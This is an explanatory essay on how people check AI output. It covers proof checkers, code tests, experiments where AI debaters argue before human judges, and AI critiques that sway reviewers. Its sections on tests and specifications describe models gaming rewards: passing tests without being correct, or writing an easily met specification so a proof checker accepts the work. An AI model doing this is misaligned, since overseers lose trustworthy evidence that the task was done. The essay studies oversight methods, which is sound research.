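Understanding a proof is also separate work from checking it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another well-known problem, came with a Lean version and a write-up that mathematicians find hard to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that, as of October 2026, Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent nearly all her time on the proof for weeks. She was working with several colleagues and an AI model to learn why the conjecture is true, which matters to anyone who wants to use the ideas elsewhere.

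### Why tests of code are weaker

A developer can also run software tests automatically, but each test tries only one input. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, it has about a 17% chance of passing 34 randomly chosen tests. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training makes this problem worse when the tests serve as the reward.

A proof can cover every input, but it only establishes the property somebody wrote down. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the result must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the result contain the same items as the original list.

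A model rewarded whenever a proof checker accepts its work gains nothing from a persuasive but faulty argument. But if the model also writes the specification, it can earn the same reward by choosing one that is easy to meet. A person should therefore write the specification, or at least approve it before the model starts on the proof.

### Two advisers instead of one

Most chatbot output has no formal statement to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

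Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this first with human debaters, mostly from a university debating team. The debaters had read a long science-fiction story, and the judges, who hadn't, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who heard both sides were right more often. Debate brought no gain when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, partly because GPT-4 offered little evidence and was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

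A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question. They also made the advisers more persuasive by having each model write several arguments and keeping the one another model found most convincing. This selection for approval made AI judges less accurate when they had a single adviser, but more accurate when they had two opposing advisers, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. They tested the effect of increasing persuasiveness only on AI judges.

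Both experiments relied on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Their software confirmed each quotation automatically, so a small machine check supported the human judgment.

Later researchers included judges who already had beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief.

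| Experiment | Who argued | Judges right, one adviser | Judges right, two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Four of the five comparisons favour debate by nine or ten points. In the last and weakest, Carro and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but the margin of error on the 58% is about ten points either way, so these judges may have ended up no better than a coin toss. The group with one adviser started at 51%, so it had less to gain from judges becoming unsure of a false belief. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve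 accuracy.

In all these experiments, one debater defended the right answer, but two chatbots may both be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own answers, with weaker AI models as judges, and debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible. Later tests in *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped once the judge was capable enough. None of these experiments tested how people cope with two wrong answers.

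### Better judgment or more confidence

Someone who has to choose between two answers can't score better just by becoming more suspicious. The gains reported by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues are therefore gains in discriminability (d′). For a choice between two answers, d′ is √2 times the z-score of the share of correct choices. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, this gives a d′ of about 0.4 for people with no help, 1.1 with one adviser and 1.7 with two.

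The judges' confidence also became more informative. When Khan and colleagues dropped judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The judges of COVID-19 claims remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is lower when people are confident about right answers and unsure about wrong ones. Judges scored 0.231 with two advisers and 0.335 with one. Someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with one adviser.

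Debate failed on a more ordinary task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check sentences that Google's Gemini had written. They could search the web, and some also got help from an AI fact-checker. The table covers the 280 sentences for which the AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

| Help from the AI | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
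|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly fewer than with no help |

The verdict drew people towards the AI's answer whether that answer was right or wrong, so overall they did no better than without help. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A single-round debate, made up of two opposing write-ups, made no significant difference in either case, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the write-ups.

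Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness when they showed people an AI's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. People's accuracy on difficult questions rose from 28% to 38%. It rose 17 points on questions the AI got right and five points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. People had improved mostly by accepting good suggestions, which is useful, but a reviewer's job is to catch bad ones.

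Pointing people to the evidence worked well in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed requests for a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without significantly changing their confidence. Reviewers got better both at rejecting requests with serious faults and at accepting those that needed only small changes, so they hadn't merely become stricter.

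Critiques from an AI can be wrong, and experts can miss the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, for a d′ of about 1.1. A critique may also bring reviewers closer to agreement without making them more accurate. In a tiny test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

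### Keeping people in practice

If machines take over routine judgments, people may lose the skill they need for the remaining ones. A programmer who reviews only unusual code changes may forget what an ordinary change looks like.

Practice seems to matter. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of fact-checkers, the fact-checkers' accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%, though some of the rise could have come from weaker fact-checkers leaving the pool. The evidence that had helped them earlier no longer did, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. None of these experiments tested people after taking routine work away from them, so it is unclear how much skill they would lose.

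But approving requests routinely is poor training. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request and rarely learn whether they should have. In Anthropic's test, those who had answered many prompts did worse than the rest. A company that automates most approvals could use some of the time it saves to have people judge cases with known answers, then tell them what they missed. This answers the objection only if the company keeps paying for the training after the automation seems to be working.

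### Which outputs have which remedy

| Output | Available remedy | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof, or program with a precise specification | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Ordinary code | Tests that played no part in training | Behaviour the tests don't cover |
| Payment or other action by an agent | Fixed limits, such as a list of approved bank accounts | Whether a permitted action is sensible |
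| Claim about a document | Software that confirms quotations, evidence shown without a verdict, debate | Whether the quotation supports the claim |
| Claim that no single document settles | Debate, with a vote among several judges | Most of the question |
| Advice on what to do | Critiques, with little evidence so far that they help | Nearly everything |

The fixed limits come closest to a security key. An agent that can pay only the accounts on a list can't send money to a thief's new account, however good the fake invoice looks. Somebody still has to decide which accounts go on the list, and a caller with a convincing story can ask that person to add one.

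The law student's question about time limits needs more than one of these remedies. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the statute. Whether the sentence applies to the student's case is open to argument, and a second model arguing for a different time limit might raise an exception that the first left out. If both models learned from raters who overlooked that exception, both may omit it.
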